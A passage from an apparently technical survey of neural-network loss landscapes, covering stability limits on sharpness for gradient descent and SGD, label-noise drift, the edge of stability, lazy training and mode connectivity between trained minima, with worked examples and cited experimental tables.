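Suppose the weights lie a small distance s from a minimum, along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The slope of the loss there is λs, so one step of gradient descent with step size η (the learning rate) changes s to

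s − ηλs = (1 − ηλ)s.

The distance shrinks if ηλ is below 2, but if ηλ is above 2, each step jumps across the minimum and lands further away on the other side. So gradient descent can settle only at minima whose sharpness is at most 2/η, unless it happens to land exactly on a sharper one.

With η = 0.1, the limit on sharpness is 20. In the diagonal network, only (2, 0) has sharpness below this limit, while (0.4, 0.8) and (0, 1) do not. Near (0, 1), the factor 1 − ηλ is at best −2.2, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 1 in nine steps. In the linear model, all three solutions have sharpness 10, and gradient descent can settle at any of them. A larger step size would not separate them, because they all become unstable above η = 0.2.

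The exact fits still available to the diagonal network at η = 0.1 range from (1.5, 0.25) to about (2.17, −0.08). Their test errors are all at most 0.31 if the true weights are (2, 0), but between 2.8 and 5.9 if the true weights are (0, 1), so the step size alone guarantees a good result in the first case and a bad one in the second.

The sharpness limit applies to the network's weights rather than to the function they compute. The network can also represent (2, 0) with u₁² = 3 and v₁² = 1, where the sharpness is 32, and gradient descent with η = 0.1 cannot settle there. At this step size, gradient descent cannot settle at any weights that represent (0, 1), but it can settle at some of those that represent (2, 0).

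Lei Wu and Weinan E, two of the three researchers behind the 2017 claim about valleys, tested this rule on neural networks in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018). They trained a fully connected network with 898,510 parameters on 1,000 FashionMNIST images of clothing, and a convolutional network with 71,410 parameters on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. They used full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss and stopped once the training loss was below 0.0001. The table gives the mean sharpness of five runs.

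| Step size η | Limit 2/η | Sharpness, FashionMNIST | Sharpness, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

The rule requires only that the sharpness stay below the limit, yet in all but one case gradient descent ended at a minimum whose sharpness was just under it. Flatter minima existed, since gradient descent found them when it took larger steps. Wu, Ma and E suggested that there might be far more sharp minima than flat ones. Later work on the course of training, described below, gave a better explanation.

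### Batch noise and stability

Stochastic gradient descent has a stricter limit, because a minimum can be stable for the average of the examples and unstable for some of them. Wu, Ma and E illustrate this with two examples in one dimension, whose losses are

min{x², 0.1(x − 1)²} and min{x², 1.9(x − 1)²}.

The average loss over two examples has minima at x = 0 and x = 1, both with a second derivative of 2, so gradient descent with η = 0.7 is stable at either. At x = 0 each example's loss also has a second derivative of 2, and a step on either one multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.4. At x = 1 the second derivatives are 0.2 and 3.8, so a step on the first example multiplies the displacement by 0.86 and a step on the second by −1.66. The distance from x = 1 therefore grows over many steps, and SGD leaves that minimum and ends at x = 0.

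More generally, let a be the mean and s the standard deviation of the examples' second derivatives at a one-dimensional minimum. With one example per batch, each step multiplies the expected squared distance by

(1 − ηa)² + η²s².

For this to be at most 1, a must be at most 2/η, as before, and s at most 1/η. Wu, Ma and E call s the non-uniformity. With many weights and batches of B examples, where B is much smaller than the training set, the limit on the non-uniformity is roughly √B/η. Smaller batches therefore exclude minima where the curvature varies widely between examples. In a linear model with squared loss, each example's Hessian is also the same at every exact fit, so batch noise excludes either all the exact fits or none.

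To test the limit, they first trained the FashionMNIST network by gradient descent with η = 0.1, then continued training from that solution with other settings. They repeated this on a harder version of the data, which had 200 extra images with random labels. The solution for the harder data had a sharpness of 19.9, just inside the limit of 20. Its non-uniformity was 51.7 and its test accuracy was 71.44%.

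| Continued with | Relevant limit | Outcome | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, η = 0.1, B = 100 | Non-uniformity 100 | Stayed | 70.90% |
| SGD, η = 0.1, B = 4 | Non-uniformity 20 | Escaped | 72.42% |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.3 | Sharpness 6.7 | Escaped | 72.69% |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.5 | Sharpness 4 | Escaped | 72.52% |

The stability limits predicted every outcome. The weights escaped in only a few steps, much faster than random noise would have carried them over a barrier, and ended in flatter regions. SGD leaves an exact fit only if small displacements grow. They presumably did not grow at the bad minima that Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas constructed, which is why small batches failed to push SGD out.

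Accuracy improved by about one percentage point, and by less on the clean data. Gradient descent with larger steps improved it as much as SGD with small batches did. Wu, Zhu and E had set aside such small differences in 2017.

The limits also depend on the optimiser. L-BFGS, a method that estimates the curvature and shortens its steps in sharp directions, can settle at almost any minimum. On the harder data, it found one with 69.5% test accuracy. SGD started from that minimum escaped to one with 73.25%.

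Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replaced the two limits with one. If a global minimum is stable for SGD with one example per batch and learning rate η, the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) is at most 2/η. For gradient descent, only the largest eigenvalue has to be at most 2/η.

The difference matters in a diagonal network with many weights. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, there are many training examples, and the network represents each βᵢ in the flattest way. The Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues are then about 8|βᵢ|. With η = 0.1, gradient descent requires every |βᵢ| to be at most 2.5, so with 1,000 weights the sum of the |βᵢ| can be as large as 2,500. SGD requires that sum to be at most 2.5. Wu and Su prove a version of this correspondence, in which the largest eigenvalue behaves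 like the ℓ∞ norm of β and the trace like the ℓ1 norm. In the two-weight example the two limits coincide, because a single training example produces only one non-zero eigenvalue.

The exact limit for any batch size came the same year. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, proved that the expected squared distance from an exact fit stays bounded only if

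η ≤ 2/λ_max(C†D), with C = ½(H ⊗ I + I ⊗ H) and D = (1 − p) H ⊗ H + p (1/n) Σᵢ Hᵢ ⊗ Hᵢ.

Here Hᵢ is the Hessian of example i, ⊗ is the Kronecker product (which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other), C† is the pseudo-inverse of C, and p = (n − B)/(B(n − 1)). The matrices have as many rows as the square of the number of weights, so the formula is hard to evaluate for a real network. It does lead to a simpler condition that every stable minimum must satisfy:

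η ≤ 2 Tr(H) / ((1 − p)‖H‖_F² + p (1/n) Σᵢ ‖Hᵢ‖_F²).

Wu and Su's bound follows from this. With one example per batch, p is 1. If the network has a single output, each Hᵢ has only one non-zero eigenvalue at an exact fit, so ‖Hᵢ‖_F equals Tr(Hᵢ). The mean of Tr(Hᵢ)² is at least the square of the mean of Tr(Hᵢ), which is Tr(H)², so η ≤ 2/Tr(H).

Mulayoff and Michaeli also point out that, by this formula, SGD with batches of B examples has the same limit as a method that usually takes full-batch steps but, with probability p, takes a step on a single random example. For a large training set, p is about 1/B. With batches of 100, only about one step in a hundred would differ from gradient descent, and SGD's limit is usually close to gradient descent's. Reducing the batch size can lower the limit but never raise it.

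All these results concern the expected squared distance, which rare large excursions can dominate. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, instead use the Lyapunov exponent, which is the average logarithm of the factor by which each step multiplies the distance. If each step multiplies the distance by 0.3 or 1.5 with equal probability, the expected square grows by 17% per step, yet a typical run converges because 0.3 × 1.5 is less than 1.

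### Drift along the set of minima

Stability analysis identifies minima where training cannot stay, but it doesn't predict where training goes after leaving them. Near an exact fit, it replaces the network with its linear approximation, which behaves like a linear model. Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that the null-space component of the weights never changes in this approximation, whatever the batches. Describing how the weights move along the set of minima requires the next term of the expansion.

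Let s again be the distance from the set of minima in a sharp direction, so that the loss is about ½λs². In a network λ varies along the set. The loss at distance s therefore also has a slope along the set, equal to ½s²∇λ, and a step of gradient descent moves the weights by

−½ηs²∇λ

in that direction, towards lower curvature. The sign of s makes no difference, so movements back and forth across the valley do not cancel. Two things are necessary for a lasting drift: λ must vary along the minima, and something must keep s away from zero. In a linear model λ is constant, so ∇λ is zero and there is no drift, however much the weights jump about.

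Noisy labels keep s away from zero. Suppose that at every step one adds fresh random noise z, with mean zero and variance σ², to the label of the chosen example. At an exact fit the step is then 2ηz∇f(xᵢ) instead of zero. These kicks are larger in sharper directions, but sharper directions also pull the weights back faster. For small η the two effects cancel exactly, and the mean of s² is about ησ² in every direction with positive curvature. Adding up the drift from all these directions gives

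−½η²σ²∇Tr(H)

per step. So SGD with label noise behaves roughly as if it were minimising R + ½ησ² Tr(H).

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved the corresponding result for networks of any depth and width with smooth activations. SGD with label noise is attracted to an exact fit if and only if that fit is a local minimum, among the exact fits, of

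(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

which is half the trace of the Hessian. (Their informal summary multiplies this penalty by the standard deviation of the noise where the calculation above has the variance.) The same sum appears in *Doubly Stochastic Models* (2023), which models SGD as a diffusion and estimates that the regularising effect of noisy labels is proportional to it.

In the diagonal version of the example, the trace is 8 Σᵢ xᵢ²(uᵢ² + vᵢ²). Its only local minimum among the exact fits is the flattest form of (2, 0), up to the sign of u₁. Training with label noise therefore leads there from almost every start, whereas without noise the end point depends on the start. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, fitting the training example takes tens of steps, but the slow drift from near (0, 1) to (2, 0) takes hundreds of thousands.

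Blanc and colleagues saw the same two stages in larger problems. In one, they tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 random linear measurements by training a 100 × 100 matrix U so that UUᵀ fit the measurements. When U started as the identity matrix, training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise. Test error stayed high without noise but fell to zero with it, though much later than training error. For random measurements, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of U, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues of UUᵀ. Minimising this sum favours low-rank matrices, much as minimising the ℓ1 norm favours sparse vectors.

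They also trained two-layer ReLU networks on 12 points in the plane. Five runs without noise fitted the points with five visibly different curves. Ten runs with noise all produced nearly the same simple curve, close to straight lines between the points. They proved for this case that whenever a fitted curve switches between bending up and bending down more often than the data require, some small change to the weights lowers the penalty without altering the fit. When they trained only one of the two layers, the effect disappeared in theory and in practice, as expected for a model that is linear in its weights.

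Practitioners rarely add noise to labels on purpose, but Blanc and colleagues point out that training with label noise of ±δ is the same as running ordinary SGD on a data set that contains every input twice, once with label y + δ and once with y − δ. No model can fit both copies, so the gradients of single examples never vanish. They suggest that ordinary SGD may drift in the same way on any data hard enough to fit.

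### The edge of stability

Gradient descent can also keep s away from zero without any noise, if its steps are too large for the minimum it is approaching. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) summarises a 2021 finding by Cohen and colleagues about this. When full-batch gradient descent trains a network, the sharpness usually rises until it reaches 2/η. The weights then begin to jump from side to side, and the sharpness hovers just above 2/η while the loss continues to fall, though no longer at every step. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability. It explains why gradient descent kept finishing at its limit in the 2018 table, since training approaches the limit from below and then stays near it.

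The drift formula explains why the sharpness hovers around 2/η. When the sharpness is above 2/η, the jumps grow, which increases s² and strengthens the drift towards lower curvature. Once the sharpness falls below 2/η, the jumps die down and the drift fades.

In the two-weight example, suppose training starts from u₁ = u₂ = v₁ = v₂ = 0.1, so that the first prediction is 0. With very small steps, training ends at about β = (0.10, 0.95), where the sharpness is 31. That point is unstable with η = 0.1. For roughly the first 20 steps at this step size, the prediction swings irregularly between about 0.1 and 3.1. It then alternates above and below the correct value of 2, getting closer each time, while β₁ gradually grows and β₂ shrinks. Training ends near (1.6, 0.2), where the sharpness is just under 20.

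These two runs differ only in step size. The larger steps reduce the test error from 4.5 to about 0.2 if the true weights are (2, 0), but increase it from 0.01 to about 3 if they are (0, 1).

In *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold of Flat Minima*, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) proved that this behaviour occurs more generally. Under the squared loss and some geometric conditions, they find coordinates in which each step moves the weights along the set of minima by an amount proportional to −s²∇λ, flips the sign of s, and shrinks the displacement in all other directions. Here λ is the sharpness and s is the displacement in the sharpest direction. Their theory covers any number of training examples, whereas an earlier one covered a single example with a single output. They also show that it applies to products of several trained matrices.

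The outcome depends on how η compares with 2/λ*, where λ* is the lowest sharpness of any exact fit nearby. In the example λ* is 16, so 2/λ* is 0.125. If η is smaller than 2/λ*, the weights settle at an exact fit that is flat enough but not the flattest, as in the run above. If η equals 2/λ*, they slowly approach the flattest fit. If η is slightly larger, they eventually keep jumping between two points on either side of the flattest fit.

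SGD is more complicated, because its sharpness levels off below 2/η, and further below for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano looked for another quantity that settles at 2/η and found one they call batch sharpness,

E[∇R_Bᵀ H_B ∇R_B] / E‖∇R_B‖²,

where R_B and H_B are the loss on a random batch and its Hessian. It measures how curved each batch's own loss is along the step that SGD is about to take. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN it rose to about 2/η and stayed there, for all the batch sizes and step sizes they tried. Now and then a run of unusually sharp batches made the loss shoot up, after which batch sharpness fell and began to climb again.

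García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, saw similar events in simulations of the model used here, in which a sharp rise in the loss came with a marked drop in the trace of the Hessian. They prove that with many weights, and fresh data at each step, both curves can be predicted, even for step sizes that do not shrink towards zero. They also cite earlier work on sparse regression in which larger steps improved SGD's solutions but worsened gradient descent's. This fits Wu and Su's distinction between a limit on the sum of the weights and a limit on the largest one.

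### Aiming for flat minima

If oscillation moves the weights towards flatter minima, one can choose the step size so that oscillation never stops too early. Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin (2026), in *A New Algorithmic Approach for Finding Flat Minima*, propose the step size

η = 4e^(−κR) R/‖∇R‖²,

for losses whose minimum is zero. Near the minima R is about ½λs² and ‖∇R‖² is about λ²s², so R/‖∇R‖² is 1/(2λ). Four times that is 2/λ, exactly the edge of stability. Without the exponential factor, each step would turn s into −s for ever. The factor makes the steps slightly shorter, so that the jumps shrink, but slowly enough that the drift along the minima can continue. For the model abx from the second section, the method moves along the curve ab = 1 to the flattest solution, a = b = 1.

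They also used it to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model, for 400 steps on text from Wikipedia. The sharpness fell from 1,475 to 27, compared with 486 for AdamW, a standard optimiser. The validation loss was 3.28, slightly worse than AdamW's 3.18. The method finds flat regions very efficiently, but in this test the flatter model was no better at predicting text (a later section discusses the general relation between flatness and prediction). Its success also depends on the network's scaling. In small networks with the mean-field scaling, which divides the output by the number of hidden units, the same steps consistently increased the sharpness.

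A network can become too flat to learn. In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) developed a method that searches at each iteration for the largest step with which gradient descent still converges. It ran at the edge of stability from the start, and on tasks with K classes it often drove the sharpness down to exactly 2/K. Sharpness can't go lower with their squared loss, because the last layer has one bias for each class and the loss has a second derivative of 2/K in each of these biases. These second derivatives are on the diagonal of the Hessian, and its largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, is at least as large as every diagonal entry.

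The points with sharpness 2/K were saddle points, not minima of the loss. The network had learned little there, and some runs remained stuck. Galli and colleagues capped the step size just below K, which made the flattest regions slightly less attractive and let training pass through somewhat sharper valleys. The stuck runs then reached low training loss and better test accuracy. The preference for low curvature helps to choose among exact fits, but it can hinder training before the network has fitted the data.

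### Networks that train like linear models

A non-convex loss is necessary for none of this to be vacuous, in the sense that some trained features must change. It is not sufficient, because training may change them too little to matter. Near the starting weights θ₀, any smooth network is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

which is a linear model with the fixed features ∇f(x; θ₀). If training reaches an exact fit before these features have changed noticeably, the results for linear models apply to the whole run. All the exact fits within reach have nearly the same curvature, and gradient descent ends near the one closest to its start. Researchers call this the kernel regime, or lazy training.

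Width is one way to get there. Take the model abx, with its single example x = 1, y = 1, and replace the product ab with a sum over m pairs of weights,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σₖ aₖbₖ x.

If every weight starts at 1 or −1, arranged so that the first prediction is 0, the smallest change that fits the example moves each weight by 1/(2√m). With m = 10,000, that is 0.005, or half a percent. The sharpness starts at 4 and changes by less than one part in 10,000. The loss is as non-convex as before. It still has far sharper minima, for instance where all the aₖ are ten times larger and all the bₖ ten times smaller, but training ends long before it gets near them.

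E, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, observed the transition in two-layer networks trained on 200 examples with 20 inputs each. As the width increased from about 10 hidden units to more than 200, the test error rose until it nearly matched that of the linear model with a frozen, random first layer. The width made little difference with the mean-field scaling. They consider the transition one reason deep learning is fragile, because an unlucky choice of width can turn a network into a worse, linear one.

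Large starting weights have the same effect as width, and the diagonal network shows this exactly. Start all four weights at α and train with very small steps. The ratio of growth is then fixed: uᵢ equals α exp(xᵢS) and vᵢ equals α exp(−xᵢS) for a common number S, which increases until the prediction is correct. This gives

βᵢ = 2α² sinh(2xᵢS).

If α is large, a tiny S is enough to fit the data. Since sinh(z) is about z for small z, β is proportional to x, and the only exact fit proportional to (1, 2) is the minimum-norm solution (0.4, 0.8). If α is small, S has to be large, and the feature with the larger value gets nearly all the weight, as with entropic mirror descent.

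| Starting weight α | End point β | Growth of u₂ | Test error, truth (2, 0) | Test error, truth (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.40, 0.80) | 0.2% | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | (0.39, 0.80) | 22% | 3.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | (0.10, 0.95) | 9.8-fold | 4.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | (0.01, 0.995) | 100-fold | 4.95 | 0.0001 |

With α = 10, the diagonal network ends at the same solution as the linear model started from zero. With α = 0.01, it ends close to the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, (0, 1), which is also the sharpest of the three solutions compared at the start of this section. A small initialization therefore favours the feature with the larger training value here, while a large step size favours the one with the smaller value.

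The scale of the starting weights shifts a diagonal network's bias between ℓ2-like and ℓ1-like, a result that *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) credits to Woodworth and colleagues (2020). One of the paper's own theorems shows how much such a bias can matter when the true weights are sparse. It assumes far more features than examples and labels without noise, and a constant κ sets the shape of the norm that selects the exact fit. The selected fit recovers the true weights when κ is below 1 but is no better than predicting zero everywhere when κ is above 1, although the training error is zero in both cases.

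With logistic loss, the kernel regime does not last, because the weights keep growing and eventually move arbitrarily far from their starting values. Vardi describes a result for diagonal networks that shows how long this can take. If training continues indefinitely, such a network favours sparse solutions whatever its starting weights. But if training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as 10⁻¹⁰, and the starting weights were large enough for that loss, the solution is still the one that minimizing the ℓ2 norm would give.

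## Whether the minima lie in separate valleys (2018 onwards)

The slow drift described in the previous section requires a continuous set of minima along which the weights can move. Wu, Zhu and E had claimed that good and bad minima lie in different valleys, but their curvature measurements could not test this.

Liao and Poggio (2017), in *Theory of Deep Learning II*, proposed a similar picture. They trained a convolutional network with 188,810 parameters on CIFAR-10 and, at several stages, started a second run from a copy of the weights with added noise. When they averaged the weights of two similar models, the new model's error was about the average of the two models' errors, or lower, but averaging two very different models raised the error. They concluded that the landscape might be a collection of basins separated by regions of higher error, each leading down to its own flat global minima.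 In a variant they called "basin-fractal", walls of raised error also divide each basin, at every level of error.

Averaging two weight vectors tests only the midpoint of the straight line between them. Two points in a horseshoe-shaped valley would fail this test too.

### Low-loss curves between trained networks

In 2018 two groups independently looked for curved paths. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, took two networks trained from different random starts, with weights w₁ and w₂, and joined them by two straight segments that meet at a bend θ. They then trained θ. Each step draws a random position t between 0 and 1 on the path, computes the loss there, and moves θ downhill. On the first half of the path the weights are

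φ(t) = (1 − 2t)w₁ + 2tθ,

so the gradient with respect to θ is 2t∇R(φ(t)), and positions near the bend have the most influence.

On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, test error rose to 90%, no better than guessing. It reached 80% for a 158-layer ResNet and 66% for a Wide ResNet. Along a path with a single bend, both training loss and test error stayed nearly constant. This path is not unique, since two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, which were 50 apart in weight space, found bends 29.6 apart.

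Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network also gives a path of constant loss, but a trivial one, because the function never changes. Garipov and colleagues showed that their path for a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100 was not of this kind. Combining the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network 40% of the way along the path reduced the error as much as combining the two endpoints. If that network had computed the same function as the endpoint, combining their predictions would not have reduced the error.

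Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, adapted a method that chemists use to find the easiest route between two states of a molecule. It places a chain of intermediate networks, called pivots, between the two minima. Each pivot moves downhill, but only perpendicular to the chain, so it cannot slide towards either minimum. The method keeps the pivots evenly spaced and adds more wherever the loss between two neighbours is too high. The highest loss on the final path is an upper limit on the true barrier, since a lower path may exist. The table shows averages over paths between ten minima of each network.

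| Network and data | Training loss at minima | Highest training loss on path | Test error at minima | Highest test error on path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |
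| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 23.7% | 24.6% |

An untrained network has a loss of 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so most of these barriers are tiny by comparison, though not zero. The loss on the ResNet-56 path rose to seven times its value at the minima, a level training had first reached about halfway through. Draxler and colleagues concluded that minima are best seen as "points on a single connected manifold of low loss". *Essentially No Energy Barrier Between Independent Fermionic Neural Quantum State Minima* (2026) uses a modified version of the same method to extend the finding to networks that represent the quantum states of particles.

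These experiments joined good minima only to other good minima, since ordinary training had produced all of them. Nobody in 2018 tried to join a good minimum to a poisoned one. According to *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019), Nguyen proved in 2019 that, under very mild assumptions, the set of weights with loss below any given level is connected. Where this theorem applies, good and bad global minima lie in the same valley, because some path joins them along which the loss stays below 0.001.

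The assumptions cannot hold for every network. In the model abx with loss (ab − 1)², the minima a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 lie on different branches of the curve ab = 1. Every path between them crosses a = 0, where the loss is 1.

One more pair of weights removes this barrier. If the model is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, with a₁ = b₁ = cos t and a₂ = b₂ = sin t, then a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ is always 1. The loss therefore stays at zero as t goes from 0 to 180 degrees and the first pair changes from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). When the first pair passes through zero, the second supplies the whole sum. Draxler and colleagues describe the same method with a spare hidden unit, which allows two other units to swap roles. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) shows that one extra unit in each layer is enough to join all the minima that differ only in the order of their units.

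Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, give an example of a narrow two-layer ReLU network in which two optimisers, AdamW and Muon, reach zero loss in regions with a provable barrier between them. Each optimiser keeps a different norm of the weights small. In a sufficiently wide network, the exact fits within one optimiser's norm limit form a connected set, but the sets for two optimisers may overlap or lie apart, depending on the strength of the regularisation. In the paper's experiments with GPT-2, a low-loss path joined a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon, although the loss on the straight line between them was high.

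### The shape of the set of minima

Counting equations explains why minima form continuous sets. With d weights and n training examples, an exact fit must satisfy n equations, f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ. Each equation normally removes one dimension, leaving a set of dimension d − n. In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) turned this count into a theorem for networks of any architecture whose outputs depend smoothly on the weights.

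The proof collects the n errors f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ into one vector H(θ), so the exact fits are the solutions of H(θ) = 0. If the gradients ∇f(xᵢ) are linearly independent at every solution, then the solutions form a smooth surface of dimension d − n, by the implicit function theorem. Sard's theorem shows that this condition fails only for exceptional labels, which an arbitrarily small change to the labels avoids. In the model abx, for example, the label 0 at x = 1 gives ab = 0, which is two lines that cross at the origin. Changing the label to 0.001 gives ab = 0.001, which is a smooth curve.

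Liao and Poggio had got the same count for networks with polynomial activations, although their argument allows the weights to be complex numbers. The surface could also be empty. Cooper proved that it isn't if the last hidden layer has at least n units and the network uses a suitable type of activation function. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) adds that much narrower networks should suffice.

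If the network has b outputs, each example contributes b equations and the dimension is d − bn. For a smooth network with as many weights as the Inception model in the random-label experiment, trained with squared loss on 50,000 images and ten outputs, the set of exact fits would have dimension 1,649,402 − 500,000 = 1,149,402. At each exact fit, the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue for every equation, and the rest are zero. Wu, Zhu and E had seen mostly near-zero eigenvalues in their networks and suspected that the minima formed a high-dimensional set. Cooper's theorem confirms this, but it doesn't determine how many separate pieces the set has.

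The same count holds for a linear model, but its set of minima is flat instead of curved. As noted in the second section, a curved set makes the loss non-convex in every neighbourhood of every solution. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* gives two arguments for this. The geometric argument is that if the loss were convex inside a small ball around a minimum, the segment between any two minima in the ball would also consist of minima, which is generally not true when the set is curved.

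The second argument uses the two terms of the Hessian. The gradient term is never negative, but it is zero in most directions. The residual term is proportional to the prediction errors, so it changes sign when the weights cross the surface of exact fits. The loss therefore has negative curvature in some direction on at least one side of the surface. For squared loss, this is certain if, for at least one example, ∇f(xᵢ) is nonzero at the solution and the matrix ∇²f(xᵢ) has rank greater than 2n.

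### A curved valley in the running example

The diagonal network has βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². With the single training example (1, 2) labelled 2, it has four weights and one equation to satisfy, so its exact fits form a three-dimensional surface. If v is fixed at zero, the loss is (u₁² + 2u₂² − 2)², and its minima form an ellipse. The ellipse includes u = (√2, 0), which represents β = (2, 0), and u = (0, 1), which represents β = (0, 1).

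Halfway along the straight line between these two points, u is (0.71, 0.5). The prediction there is 1 instead of 2, so the loss is 1. Anyone who checked only this line would report two basins with a barrier between them. But the curve

u = (√2 cos t, sin t)

also joins them, and on it the prediction is 2cos²t + 2sin²t = 2. The loss is zero all the way. The sharpness, by the previous section's formula, is 16 + 16 sin²t.

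| t | Weights β | Training loss | Sharpness | Test error, truth (2, 0) | Test error, truth (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (2, 0) | 0 | 16 | 0 | 5 |
| 30° | (1.5, 0.25) | 0 | 20 | 0.31 | 2.8 |
| 60° | (0.5, 0.75) | 0 | 28 | 2.8 | 0.31 |
| 90° | (0, 1) | 0 | 32 | 5 | 0 |

The method of Garipov and colleagues comes close to finding this curve. A path with a single bend on the ellipse, at u = (1, 0.71), has a maximum loss of 0.086. Moving the bend outwards by about 5% roughly halves this maximum.

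Every other exact fit belongs to the same valley, including the very bad (−18, 10). From any exact fit, one can reach the ellipse by shrinking v to zero while rescaling u to keep the prediction at 2. Good and bad minima therefore lie in the same valley here, even though the loss is non-convex.

The linear model's minima are also connected, by the straight line from (2, 0) to (0, 1), and the sharpness is 10 everywhere on it. In this example, non-convexity bends the valley and makes its curvature vary along its length, but it does not separate the good minima from the bad ones.

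The changing curvature can still separate the minima where gradient descent can settle. The points u = (√2, 0) and u = (−√2, 0) both represent (2, 0), and any zero-loss path between them must pass through u₁ = 0. There the equation requires u₂² ≥ 1, so the sharpness is at least 32. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 can settle only where the sharpness is at most 20. The minima where it can settle therefore form two separate regions, one around each of these points, even though zero-loss paths connect them.

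### Barriers from symmetry

A barrier on the straight line between two minima does not always mean that they compute different functions. The networks at u = (√2, 0) and u = (−√2, 0) compute the same function, but halfway between them all the weights are zero and the loss is 4. Flipping the sign of u₁ in one of them makes the weights identical and removes the barrier. No choice of signs removes the barrier of 1 between (√2, 0) and (0, 1), which represent different functions.

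Larger networks have many more symmetries of this kind. Swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculated that a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings. They tested a 2021 conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that, after a suitable reordering, most solutions found by SGD have no barrier on the straight line between them.

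Their fastest method reorders the second network's units, one layer at a time, to make its weights as similar as possible to the first network's. It repeats this until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes. They measured the barrier as the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two endpoints. Reordering removed the barrier on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it did so only for ResNets much wider than usual. On ImageNet, a far larger image collection, it reduced the barrier by 67%. *BUMP* (2026) gives the width needed as 16 to 32 times the usual, and credits later researchers with extending the method to other kinds of normalisation.

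Reordering is often not enough for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, also used rotations, which can be applied to the vectors that pass between a transformer's layers and undone in the adjacent weights. With these and other symmetries, they found straight lines with little or no barrier between independently trained Vision Transformers, and between GPT-2 models. Another approach removes the symmetry before training. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes networks in which some of each unit's weights are fixed in advance, so the units are no longer interchangeable. The loss is then low along straight lines between the trained networks without any matching.

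Rescaling can also cause barriers. In the model abx, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) for (a, b) compute the same function and lie on the same branch of minima, but the loss halfway between them is about 4.1. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) attributes low-loss paths to continuous symmetries like this one, and also derives cases in which the loss does not stay low along the straight line between minima.

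Much of the evidence for separate basins therefore came from comparing solutions of the same kind whose units were in a different order. But these experiments, too, compared only good networks. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a counterexample: two solutions with a barrier on the straight line between them, however their units are reordered. Because SGD would not normally find such solutions, the researchers attribute the absence of barriers in their experiments to training rather than to the architecture.

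### Barriers between different strategies

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found barriers that did correspond to a difference in behaviour. They studied 100 copies of the language model BERT that had been fine-tuned (trained further) to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data.

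A model can do well on this task by answering yes whenever the two sentences share their words. Under this shortcut, "The dog scared the cat" would imply "The dog was scared by the cat". A diagnostic test contains sentence pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

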